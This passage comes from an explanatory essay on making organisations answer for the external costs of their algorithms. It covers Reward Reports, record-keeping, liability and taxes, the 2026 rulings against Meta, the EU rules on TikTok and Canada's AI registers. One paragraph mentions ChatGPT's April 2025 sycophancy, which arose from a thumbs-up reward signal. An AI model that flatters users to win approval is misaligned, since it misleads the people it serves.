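Companies already publish documents such as model cards, which describe a trained model and how well it performs. Gilbert and colleagues think these are too static, because a system that acts on the world also changes it. They distinguish three kinds of feedback. In control feedback, the system reacts to what it observes, as when the navigation app detects a queue and selects another road. In behaviour feedback, new data change the system's rules, as when engineers retrain the app on last month's trips. In exogenous feedback, the world around the system changes in response to it, as when families move away from a street the app has made busy, or the council installs speed bumps there.

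External costs often arise through exogenous feedback. Gilbert and colleagues argue that designers can't avoid this, since no target can include everything that might happen in response to it. Their proposed report therefore has update triggers and a changelog, which make it a running history. The triggers can also give outsiders some power, since one suggestion is to let a group of stakeholders demand an audit.

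One of their examples is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT that Meta released in 2022. It collected users' feedback so that its developers could improve it. Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers on its Reward Report and asked, among other things, what the chatbot would have to say before Meta took it offline and who could veto its public operation. OpenAI could usefully have asked the same questions about ChatGPT in April 2025. The report's field for known failure modes would also have given staff a reason to write "sycophancy" next to the new thumbs-up signal, making it easier to notice that they had no test for it.

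*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* proposes these reports and gives examples, but does not test whether companies that write them cause less harm. The designers fill in the report themselves, so they can leave out the same costs they left out of the target. The form has fields for the organisation responsible and a contact, but no separate field for a person with the power to change the target. A company should add one, and have somebody outside the product team check the list of stakeholders.

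### What record-keeping does to an organisation

Keeping records also changes how people work. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on an idea Philip Agre developed in the 1990s. Agre observed that before a computer can track an activity, someone has to divide it into steps the computer can record. Managers then reorganise the work around those steps, and workers adapt to being tracked. Chappidi and colleagues call this process "accountability capture" when an organisation keeps the records to answer for its algorithms.

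One example is software that monitors whether employees come to the office. To justify warnings or dismissals, an employer has to define attendance and record it, perhaps by counting how often each person taps a card at the door. Some employees respond by tapping in, having a coffee and going home. Amazon reportedly responded by requiring visits of at least two hours. The attendance record has become a target, and people adapt to it as they do to other targets.

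Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. The researchers recruited participants from 21 countries and many industries through Prolific, an online research platform. They asked what records the participants' organisations kept, why they kept them and what had changed as a result.

| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
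| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| Records help to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Records help the organisation comply with laws and regulations | 31% |
| Employees have resisted or evaded record-keeping | 23% |
| The organisation must record things that it would prefer not to | 16% |

Of the 58 respondents who reported changes in their organisation, 50 said the changes were positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful or taken documentation more seriously. Others said colleagues had become depressed or less active at work, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". One respondent had seen people alter large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then change it back after the audit. An owner who believed those records would have been worse informed than one who had no records.

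Most of the survey's respondents had no more than five years' experience, and each could describe only what they had seen at their own workplace. Nobody checked their answers against the records. The systems ranged from hiring to logistics, so the 23% is not an estimate of how often people would evade a Reward Report. But the survey is enough to show that evasion happens in ordinary workplaces, and someone designing a report should expect it.

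The case for keeping records remains strong. In the earlier hospital software example, the executive's memo was the only evidence that he was reckless rather than ignorant. A record also protects the engineer who raised a concern, since her managers can't later claim that nobody warned them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's investigators used AI to search more than 7 billion logs. Without those logs, neither OpenAI nor the outside reviewers could have reconstructed so much of what had happened. The breach also shows that records are of little use while nobody with authority is reading them.

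The problem is mostly which records a company keeps and how it uses them. An owner needs to know who chose the target, which alternatives they rejected, what warnings they received and how they responded, but rarely how long an engineer spent at his desk. If the company uses warnings to judge staff, people will write fewer of them. It would do better to keep these records out of performance reviews and have someone outside the team check a few random entries against what happened.

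Bystanders are also easy to leave out of the records. In the survey, 41% of responses mentioned recording information about users, but only 9% mentioned other people affected by the system's results. Some of this restraint is good for privacy. The navigation company can count cars and keep a paramedic's warning without recording who lives in each house.

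## Making the organisation pay through liability and taxes

The head of routing will find it easier to protect residents if harming them costs her company money. Governments can tax the harm, and courts can make the company compensate the people it hurts. The two methods need different information, and some kinds of harm fall outside both.

### Taxes, bargains and cheap precautions

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou based his tax on the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. In the traffic example, the city would charge the company the value of 2 minutes per diverted car. A company that counts every minute its drivers save would then divert 200 cars instead of 400. A penalty in the company's own software would have the same effect, but the company could remove it at any time. The city would have to count the cars and estimate the harm, which is greater outside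 a school than beside a warehouse, but it wouldn't have to understand the routing algorithm or prove that anyone was careless. Residents would get nothing for the 200 cars that still come unless the city passed the money on to them.

Ronald Coase thought economists turned to taxes too quickly. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he pointed out that stopping a harm also hurts someone, in this case the drivers. He argued that if the two sides could bargain without cost, they would settle on the efficient number of cars whichever side had the legal right. If the company may divert as many cars as it likes, residents could pay it to cut the number from 400 to 200. Drivers would lose 200 minutes and residents would be spared the equivalent of 400, so a payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off. If residents instead have a right to a quiet street, the company could buy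 their permission for 200 cars, because drivers would gain 600 minutes and residents would lose the equivalent of 400. Both bargains end at 200 cars, but it matters a great deal to the residents whether they pay or are paid.

The argument depends on low transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding the other side, reaching agreement and enforcing it. Coase knew that these are often high. If a minute is worth 25 cents and the street has 200 households, the quieter street is worth 50 cents a morning to each household. Few would spend an evening negotiating for that, and any that refused to contribute would enjoy the quiet anyway. Most wouldn't know which app was sending the cars. A company can realistically bargain with a city council or a hospital, but not with everyone its target affects.

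In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that putting the cost of a harm on whoever could avoid it most cheaply would help to reduce the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. If the city can block a side street with barriers for $30,000, while the company's engineers can make the app avoid it for $500, the company should bear the cost of the harm. A company that controls its target can often avoid the harm most cheaply, because it can change one setting, while thousands of bystanders would each have to protect themselves. But the city may know about a school fair that the company could discover only by sending inspectors. In that case, the law could make the company liable only once the city has warned it.

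### Careful driving and too much driving

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas a negligence rule makes it pay only if it took too little care. Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that the choice between these rules affects how much of an activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it.

Let *u*(*q*) be the drivers' gain from diverting *q* cars, *x* the cost of care per car, and *h*(*x*) the harm that each car still does after that care. The best result for everyone maximises

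*u*(*q*) − *q* × [*x* + *h*(*x*)]

Under strict liability, the company pays for both the care and the harm, so it has a reason to maximise this total. Under negligence, a company that takes the required care *x*\* owes nothing, so it maximises *u*(*q*) − *qx*\* and ignores the remaining harm.

Suppose a court accepts a warning notice as adequate care. The company can then meet its duty at no cost by asking drivers in the app to be considerate on side streets. This has no effect, and the company goes on diverting 400 cars. Strict liability, like the tax, would halve that number.

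A stricter standard of care solves only part of the problem. Suppose the app can choose side streets with wide pavements, which adds 0.2 minutes to each car's journey and cuts the harm from 2 to 1.2.

| Rule | Cars diverted | Harm to residents | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence; a notice is enough | 400 | 800 | 0 |
| Negligence; the court requires wider streets | 380 | 456 | 266 |
| Strict liability; the company chooses wider streets | 260 | 312 | 338 |

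A court could in theory treat adding the 261st car as careless, but it would have to know how much drivers gain from each additional car. Shavell assumed that courts usually can't judge this.

One weakness of strict liability is that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid harm themselves, though this matters little for a family that already lives on the affected street. An advantage is that it gives a company less reason to stay ignorant of the harm it causes. Under negligence, an internal study that reveals harm may lose the company its case, whereas under strict liability the company owes damages anyway and the study could help reduce them.

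### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury applied negligence law to features that social media companies had built to hold people's attention. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the apps had addicted her and worsened her mental health. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, which left YouTube and Instagram's owner, Meta, as the defendants.

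Kaley's lawyers focused on design because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Indian Express' *Social media addiction trial* (2026) explains that this law had ended most earlier lawsuits before they reached a jury. The lawyers drew instead on product liability law, under which a manufacturer can be liable for how it built something. Jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen.

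Negligence required a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and harm. The companies' conduct had to be a substantial factor in her problems, but not the only cause. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media, and that she had averaged one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. That average starts in 2020, when she was about 14, so it leaves out most of her childhood.

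The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours. It found both companies negligent in their design and in failing to warn users. It also found malice, which in California requires a conscious disregard for safety. NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, about $4.2 million, and YouTube's was 30%, about $1.8 million. Both companies asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside. She refused in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both appealed in July.

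Meta can easily afford $4.2 million, but thousands of similar cases are waiting. Kaley's was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what the others are worth. The second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection, when Snap settled with two teenagers who had already settled with the other companies. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the next bellwether trials should begin in March 2027. Settlements pay the plaintiffs sooner, but they leave companies with only one verdict, now under appeal, from which to learn which designs are negligent.

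A company could answer the failure-to-warn claim by adding a notice and keeping its target, as the navigation company did. The design claim is harder to answer with such a small change.

### Whether design is separate from speech

Critics of the verdict reject the distinction between design and content. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick imagines an Instagram with the same endless scroll, autoplay and notifications, but where every video shows paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, and concludes that any harm comes from the content. Masnick also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who says that arranging other people's posts is an editorial decision, which Section 230 should protect. Every search engine and forum has to arrange content, so Masnick fears that lawyers will use the same theory against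 small websites that cannot afford a trial.

The paint example shows that content is necessary for the harm, but not that design makes no difference. We could test whether design matters by keeping the videos the same and changing the design, for instance by turning off notifications at two in the morning. If teenagers then sleep better, the notifications were part of the cause.

The objection is stronger against claims about ranking. Suppose Instagram shows a girl fifty videos about dieting because its software predicts that she will watch them. Changing the target would change which videos she sees, so a court that ordered the change would be influencing the selection of speech. Some American judges may find such an order unconstitutional even if the ranking does harm. Design-based liability is therefore easier to defend for features such as night-time notifications than for the target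 itself.

### New Mexico's pollution case

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta deals more directly with people outside the transaction. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled young users about the risks of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations of consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard three weeks of evidence without a jury on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. He ruled on 6 August that it had.

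The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records testimony about Meta's optimisation target from Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms. He said that Meta's software learns to show people whatever will engage them, and that it could learn to serve other goals, such as safety, education or what users say they value. The judge also found that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments. In an internal test in 2019, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to suspected groomers were teenagers, which was one result of recommending whatever a user already responds to.

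Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory to limit what the judge could order. It argued that a court may make a factory stop its emissions but shouldn't close it or make it treat illnesses it didn't cause. The judge agreed and applied the comparison to Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the harm to children as its pollution.

He found that some of this harm fell on families, schools, hospitals and the police. Teachers described competing with Instagram for their pupils' attention. A police commander testified that officers needed a warrant to open about 75% of Meta's reports of suspected child abuse, because no Meta employee had looked at them first. Skipping that review saved Meta's staff time but left police officers and judges to spend time on warrants.

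Causation was the most disputed question. Zachary Ward, a health scientist who testified for the state, estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such harm. The judge thought they had looked at the evidence too narrowly and accepted Ward's analysis. His estimate is still uncertain, because he could adjust only for the influences recorded in the 2023 survey he used, and teenagers may turn to social media because they are already unhappy. The estimate also covers every platform. The judge acknowledged that Snapchat, TikTok and others shared responsibility, and held Meta liable only for its own contribution.

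He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. He also ordered design changes, listed in KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Users under 18 may spend no more than 90 hours a month on the platforms, or about three hours a day. Meta must stop sending them notifications at night and during school, hide the number of likes on their posts, and restrict contact from adults. Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) report in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* that the decree also bars Meta's chatbots from engaging children in romantic or sexual conversations, and lasts five years.

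The judge did not order changes to the ranking algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, citing Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech. Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) reports that he also thought restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage, because its rivals use the same features. The changes he did order apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal. The order therefore limits how far Meta can pursue engagement but leaves engagement as the target, even though the judge found that engagement-based design was harming children.

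### The states' settlement

On 26 August Meta settled with a coalition of 51 attorneys general, a week into a federal trial in California. A settlement is a bargain of the kind Coase described. Here the states negotiated for millions of families who could never have negotiated with Meta one by one.

Meta denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. They can also choose a feed that is not personalised by an algorithm. EPIC, a privacy group, adds that they will be able to turn off autoplay, and that parents can make either choice the default. The New Mexico judge felt unable to change these features,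 but a company can agree to changes that a court might have no power to impose.

If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms, the settlement also lowers Meta's default limit to one hour and extends the night-time block to nine hours. About $5 billion of the payment depends on their joining. It makes sense to ask more of Meta once its rivals are bound too, because a rule for one company may send teenagers to the others.

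Critics say the settlement leaves the cause in place. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine* calculates that $1.7 billion a year is about ten days of Meta's profit. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, told NPR that the settlement was "hardly a body blow", as WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports. But the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) reports that legal costs of roughly $10 billion tied to the agreement helped cut Meta's operating income for the quarter by 37%.

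The structure of the payment matters more than its size. A Pigouvian tax rises with each extra unit of harm, so it affects a company's next decision. Meta will owe the states the same amount whether its feed becomes more or less harmful. Any pressure to improve has to come from the new limits, their enforcement and the remaining lawsuits. New Mexico, Texas and Florida stayed outside the deal, according to Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'*, and the deal does not end the cases brought by individual families.

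### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union uses strict liability for defective products, and its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the 1985 version covered downloaded software. The new version covers apps and AI systems, including those that run on a company's own servers, but not free software developed outside a commercial activity. It also covers digital services that a product needs in order to work, such as the supply of traffic data to a navigation system.

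An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness or be a customer. A cyclist hit by a diverted car could therefore sue the navigation company as well as the driver. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It is uncertain whether courts will treat a badly chosen target as a defect. The man the hospital software ranked too low would have a reasonable case, since the company sold the software to find patients like him.

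Several provisions help claimants who can't see how a system works. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

The directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove it in some circumstances. A company that still controls its software through updates can't rely only on what people knew at launch. By 2027, for example, the hospital company could hardly claim that nobody knew what was wrong with predicting spending.

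The directive leaves out many external costs. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination on their own. Residents can't claim for noise or a lost sense of safety unless it makes them ill. Only human beings can claim, so a city can't recover the cost of worn roads, and a company in Hugging Face's position would have to use another law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, which could have helped victims of discrimination, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

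The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state must first pass a law to put them into effect. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, leaving its parliament about a year to pass it. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a company. Courts there must interpret existing law to match the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to seek compensation from the state.

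### Taxing advertisements

Some economists would tax digital advertising because it pays for feeds that hold people's attention. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed a 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. Existing taxes are much lower. Britain introduced a 2% tax on the revenue of search engines, social media and online marketplaces in 2020, and Maryland passed a tax of 2.5% to 10% on digital advertising in 2021.

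A revenue tax takes the same share of revenue whether or not earning it caused harm. Suppose a platform can earn $100 million from an angry feed that does $30 million of harm, or $90 million from a calm feed that does $10 million. With a 10% revenue tax, it keeps $90 million from the angry feed and $81 million from the calm one, so it still chooses the angry feed. If it had to pay for the harm instead, it would keep $70 million from the angry feed and $80 million from the calm one, so it would choose the calm feed.

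The revenue tax could also lead the platform to drop advertisements, since it would do better without them if it could earn $92 million from subscriptions, which this tax doesn't cover. Acemoglu and Johnson hope for a shift of this kind, but it probably needs a rate far above Britain's. Companies can also pass on a small tax, as Google did with Britain's by adding a 2% fee to advertisers' bills. The tax raises money that a government could spend on mental health or roads, but a low rate will do little to change which target a feed's designers choose.

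A tax on the harm itself would be better if governments could measure it. But nobody can measure hostility between neighbours as accurately as governments can count cars on a street, and a platform would soon learn to satisfy whatever index the tax authority adopted, whether or not hostility fell.

### Insurance and companies that cannot pay

Liability has little effect on a company that would go bankrupt before paying. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000. But the start-up can lose only $1 million, so its own expected cost is $10,000, and it won't spend $20,000 on a precaution that would remove the risk.

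Compulsory insurance can correct this if the insurer can see whether the start-up has taken the precaution. The insurer would charge at least $500,000 to cover the risk if the start-up hadn't taken it, so the start-up would spend the $20,000. If the insurer can't tell, the premium is the same either way, and insurance may even make the company less careful. An insurer would therefore want to know what a system's target is, what the target leaves out and who can stop a launch.

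It is doubtful whether insurers do this well. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often do little to make their customers safer, partly because a customer may take one insurer's safety advice to a rival. AI risks are also hard to price because there are few past claims and one faulty model may hurt thousands of people at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI.

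Insurance policies also tend to exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended, so a company that keeps a target after learning that it causes harm may not be covered. California doesn't allow insurance to cover punitive damages, so Meta and YouTube would have to pay the punitive half of Kaley's award themselves.

### Small losses and uncertain causes

If a navigation app costs each of 10,000 residents $40 a year, it does $400,000 of harm a year, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $40. Harm spread this widely is better suited to a tax, or to a lawsuit that a public authority brings on everyone's behalf. New Mexico brought such a lawsuit, and the state could sue for harm that no single family could have afforded to prove.

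A state can also use statistics that wouldn't be enough to prove an individual's case. Ward estimated that 21% of the young New Mexicans with a mental health problem would not have had it without social media. A randomly chosen girl from this group couldn't use that figure alone to show that social media had more likely than not caused her problem, because for 79% of them it hadn't. If courts required each person to prove this and nobody had better evidence, the companies would pay nothing for the 21%. If the figure were 60%, they might pay everyone, including the 40% whose problems had other causes. Kaley avoided this difficulty by using detailed evidence about her own life, which is expensive to collect.

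Some courts have divided liability among companies instead. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California heard a case about a drug that had caused cancer in the daughters of women who took it while pregnant. Decades later, the daughters couldn't identify the manufacturer, so the court let them recover damages from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Similarly, if three navigation apps congest the same street, each could pay in proportion to the number of cars it sends there. This would work less well for social media, because an hour on one platform may do more harm than an hour on another.

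### Making companies pay too much

A charge equal to the harm can be too high for a company that collects only part of the benefit. Suppose the navigation company earns a tenth of the value of the time it saves drivers. For the first diverted car, it earns the equivalent of 0.4 minutes and pays the equivalent of 2, so it diverts no cars, and the net benefit of diverting 200 is lost. The company would divert the right number only if it could charge drivers what the faster route is worth to them. This problem is especially likely with free services that greatly benefit their users.

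Penalties can also bear little relation to the harm. In a separate case in October 2026, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for more than 43 million violations that involved misleading Facebook users about privacy and other matters. Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) reports that state law supported a penalty of over $219 billion, which the judge reduced, and that Meta had asked for no more than $3.45 billion. Meta's lawyer objected that the jury had not found that any resident had seen the statements or suffered from them, according to International Business Times' *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico*. The award is on hold while Meta appeals.

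A penalty above the measured harm can be justified. If courts catch a company only once in every four times it does harm, it should pay four times the damage when they do, or it will profit on average. Setting such a penalty requires estimates of the harm and of the chance of escape. A fixed sum per violation uses neither, so the total could be far too high or too low.

Excessive liability would also harm bystanders and users. Biedscheid found that social media helps people keep in touch, find support they lack at home and promote small businesses, and he tried to avoid orders that would make Meta's platforms unworkable. A navigation company that fears ruinous damages may withdraw from a city altogether, removing even the routes that harmed nobody.

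## Letting outsiders inspect, object and obtain repair

Courts usually act only after harm has happened, and only when someone has learned enough to bring a case. Residents of a busy side street seldom know which app is sending the cars, and the company may prefer not to tell them. Regulators, researchers and residents can correct a target sooner if they can inspect the system and the company has to answer them.

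### What a company cannot or will not do alone

A company that profits from leaving costs to others may have no incentive to correct its target, and even a well-meaning company may be unable to. Overdorf and colleagues think that even if Waze knew what every resident needs and the peculiarities of every street, it probably couldn't afford to run a service that respected all of this, and it couldn't control how its routes combine with those of rival apps. They add that the people a system affects know their own losses best, since they don't have to model them.

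Residents can supply facts that the company lacks. Researchers can compare several apps. A regulator can demand internal data and punish a company that refuses, which matters most when the company already knows about the harm and has decided to accept it.

### A yearly cycle for Europe's largest platforms

The Digital Services Act, which the European Union adopted in 2022, gives some of these outsiders roles to perform in a fixed order. Its strictest rules apply to search engines and online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

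1. **Risk assessment.** Every year, the platform must assess the systemic risks that its design and algorithms create. These include risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. It must also do this before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks.
2. **Mitigation.** It must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, which can include changing its recommendation algorithm.
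3. **Audit.** It must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. It publishes the assessment and the audit report, but may remove confidential material.
4. **Researcher access.** It must let qualified researchers study its public data. Since October 2025, researchers whom a national regulator has approved can also request internal data.
5. **Enforcement.** The European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate the platform and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

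The rule about new features has already worked once. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for watching videos, without first assessing the risk of addiction. The Commission opened proceedings, and TikTok suspended the rewards within days. The case ended in August, after 105 days, with a binding commitment from TikTok to withdraw the rewards from the EU.

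The Act covers some harm to bystanders, such as harm to elections, which affect people who never use the platform. Google Maps is on the Commission's list of very large platforms, so Google has to assess the service's risks every year. Cut-through traffic arguably belongs in that assessment as a risk to physical well-being. But legislators were thinking mainly about online content, and only a determined regulator would apply the Act to traffic on side streets.

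### The case against TikTok's feed

The Commission's investigation of TikTok's main app has gone more slowly. It began in February 2024 and covered addictive design, among other subjects. Nairametrics' *EU rules TikTok’s addictive design breaches law, risks 6% global turnover fine* (2026) reports that officials examined the company's risk assessments, its internal data and scientific research on behavioural addiction.

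On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had broken the law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*, a spokesman said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on the app, and that 13- to 18-year-olds used it more than any other platform after midnight.

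These figures don't show that the design caused the heavy use or that the use made anyone ill, but the Commission doesn't have to prove either. It has to show that TikTok failed to assess a risk properly or to take effective measures against it, which is much easier than linking one girl's illness to one app.

TikTok sets a daily limit of one hour for users aged 13 to 17 and gives parents controls called Family Pairing. The Commission thought teenagers could dismiss the time warnings too easily, and that the controls required too much time and skill from parents. TikTok replied that no single approach to screen time suits everyone, which is true but a poor defence of a warning that a 13-year-old can dismiss.

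The Commission wants TikTok to change the basic design of the service. Its examples, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, are disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks (including at night), and adapting the recommendation system. The last goes further than the New Mexico judge felt able to go with Meta.

In July 2026 the European Commission added a preliminary finding about the protection of minors, and on 6 November it reached another about TikTok's "For You" feed itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which recommendations lead a user to more and more harmful material of the same kind. Euronews covered the announcement in *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The Commission was especially worried about young people and vulnerable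 adults who repeatedly see content that can damage their mental health.

Outsiders had found this effect first. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, points to two Amnesty International studies that documented how the feed could draw children who watched mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. The first came out in 2023, three years before the Commission's finding.

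All three findings are preliminary. TikTok can reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine could be about $11 billion. X received the first fine under the Act in December 2025, which was far smaller, at about £104 million.

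The delay is the main weakness of the process. A girl who had just turned 13 when the investigation opened was nearly 16 by the November finding, and TikTok still didn't have to change her feed.

### Whether the assessments name the target

A useful risk assessment would state what the ranking algorithm is designed to increase and how much harm that does. For TikTok, some of this information has been public since 2021, when The New York Times described an internal document about the feed. The algorithm scored each video using a weighted sum of the predicted chances of a like, a comment and a play, and the expected watching time. According to the document, the company's ultimate goal was more daily users, which it pursued through retention and time spent.

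An assessment that started from this target could examine how teenagers' use at night changes when TikTok gives watching time less weight, which TikTok could test with an experiment. But in its February announcement, the Commission criticised TikTok's assessment for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok presumably has those numbers, since it optimises time spent.

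Other platforms have the same problem. In 2025, a coalition of civil society groups reviewed the first published assessments and complained that platforms had concentrated on harmful posts and neglected their own design choices. It also found too little data for outsiders to judge whether the safeguards worked. The Act requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommendations, but a platform can meet this requirement by listing signals, such as likes and watching time, without stating what it uses them to maximise. The confidential versions of the assessments may contain more, though the Commission's findings suggest that TikTok's did not contain enough.

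### Canada's assessment of visa software

Canada's federal government has its own assessment for software that helps officials make decisions. The department answers a standard questionnaire, and the score places the system on one of four impact levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. They compared the assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

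The software sorts applications by complexity. It can decide that a simple application meets the eligibility rules, after which an officer checks for any other reason to keep the person out. Only officers can refuse an application, and they don't see the rules the software used. The software is a decision tree, which works through a series of simple questions about each application. The peer reviewers suggested more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it is easier to explain.

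The system is careful by the questionnaire's standards, but the questionnaire leaves little room for explanation. Only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a long answer. The department scored the system at level two, a moderate impact, and rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

Applicants could not learn from the assessment which facts about them the software used, where it drew the line between simple and complex cases, or how its sorting affected their wait. The department reported testing for bias, but much of the supporting material isn't public. The assessment covers gender but has little on nationality or wealth, which applicants often asked about.

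The researchers collected about 3,200 posts from five forums on Canadian immigration, where people tried to work out answers together. Roughly 5% of the posts concerned visitor visas. One writer's friend needed a visa for a four-hour stopover in Canada. The friend reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay, and an officer refused him partly because his finances were insufficient. "Is this not enough?" the writer asked. Others compared waiting times, which the official estimate put at more than 390 days, up from about 210. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November. She had applied for them again after a first refusal and worried that another could harm their chances in future.

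For her, a delay could not be undone, because a visa in January would be no use for a birth in November. Das and colleagues argue that the assessment misses this sort of harm. They add that the software mainly saves time for people with simple applications, who had the least to worry about.

The posts can't show that the software made anyone wait longer, and officers made the refusals. Applicants who post on Reddit may also have had worse experiences than most. But the study shows that the government can document a system thoroughly for auditors without telling applicants anything that would help them correct a mistake.

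### A register of 409 systems

In November 2025 Canada published a register of the AI systems that federal bodies use or are developing. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry, counting the answers in the fixed fields and coding the written descriptions for what departments disclosed about the software, the organisation around it, and the judgement of the people who use it.

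| In the register | |
|---|---|
| Systems | 409 |
| Federal bodies with an entry, out of more than 200 | 42 |
| Systems for the government's internal use | 86% |
| Systems still in development | 44% |
| Systems that use personal information | 21.4% |
| Entries that don't specify their data | 24.4% |

Departments described the technology in some detail but rarely explained how they train staff to use it, what happens when it is wrong, or when an official may overrule it. For example, the entry for a system that checks identity documents by computer mentions automation "when certain criteria are met" without giving the criteria. Under "results", departments often wrote about reducing workloads and backlogs. These are targets of a kind, but they cover only the benefits the department hopes for and leave out anyone who might lose.

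Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". They studied only the entries, so they can't say how well any of the systems work, or whether departments deal with complaints elsewhere. The register is still worth having, because people can't object to a system they don't know about. It would be more useful if, alongside its fields for a system's name, developer and data, it had fields for the target, the people affected and how to object.

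Canada's document requirements, unlike the European ones, aren't enforced with fines, but in both places the organisation writes the first account of its own risks. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "symbolic compliance" for cases where an organisation's practices don't match its public claims or audit reports. Outsiders can't detect this from the documents alone, so someone has to test the system.

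### How soon an audit expires

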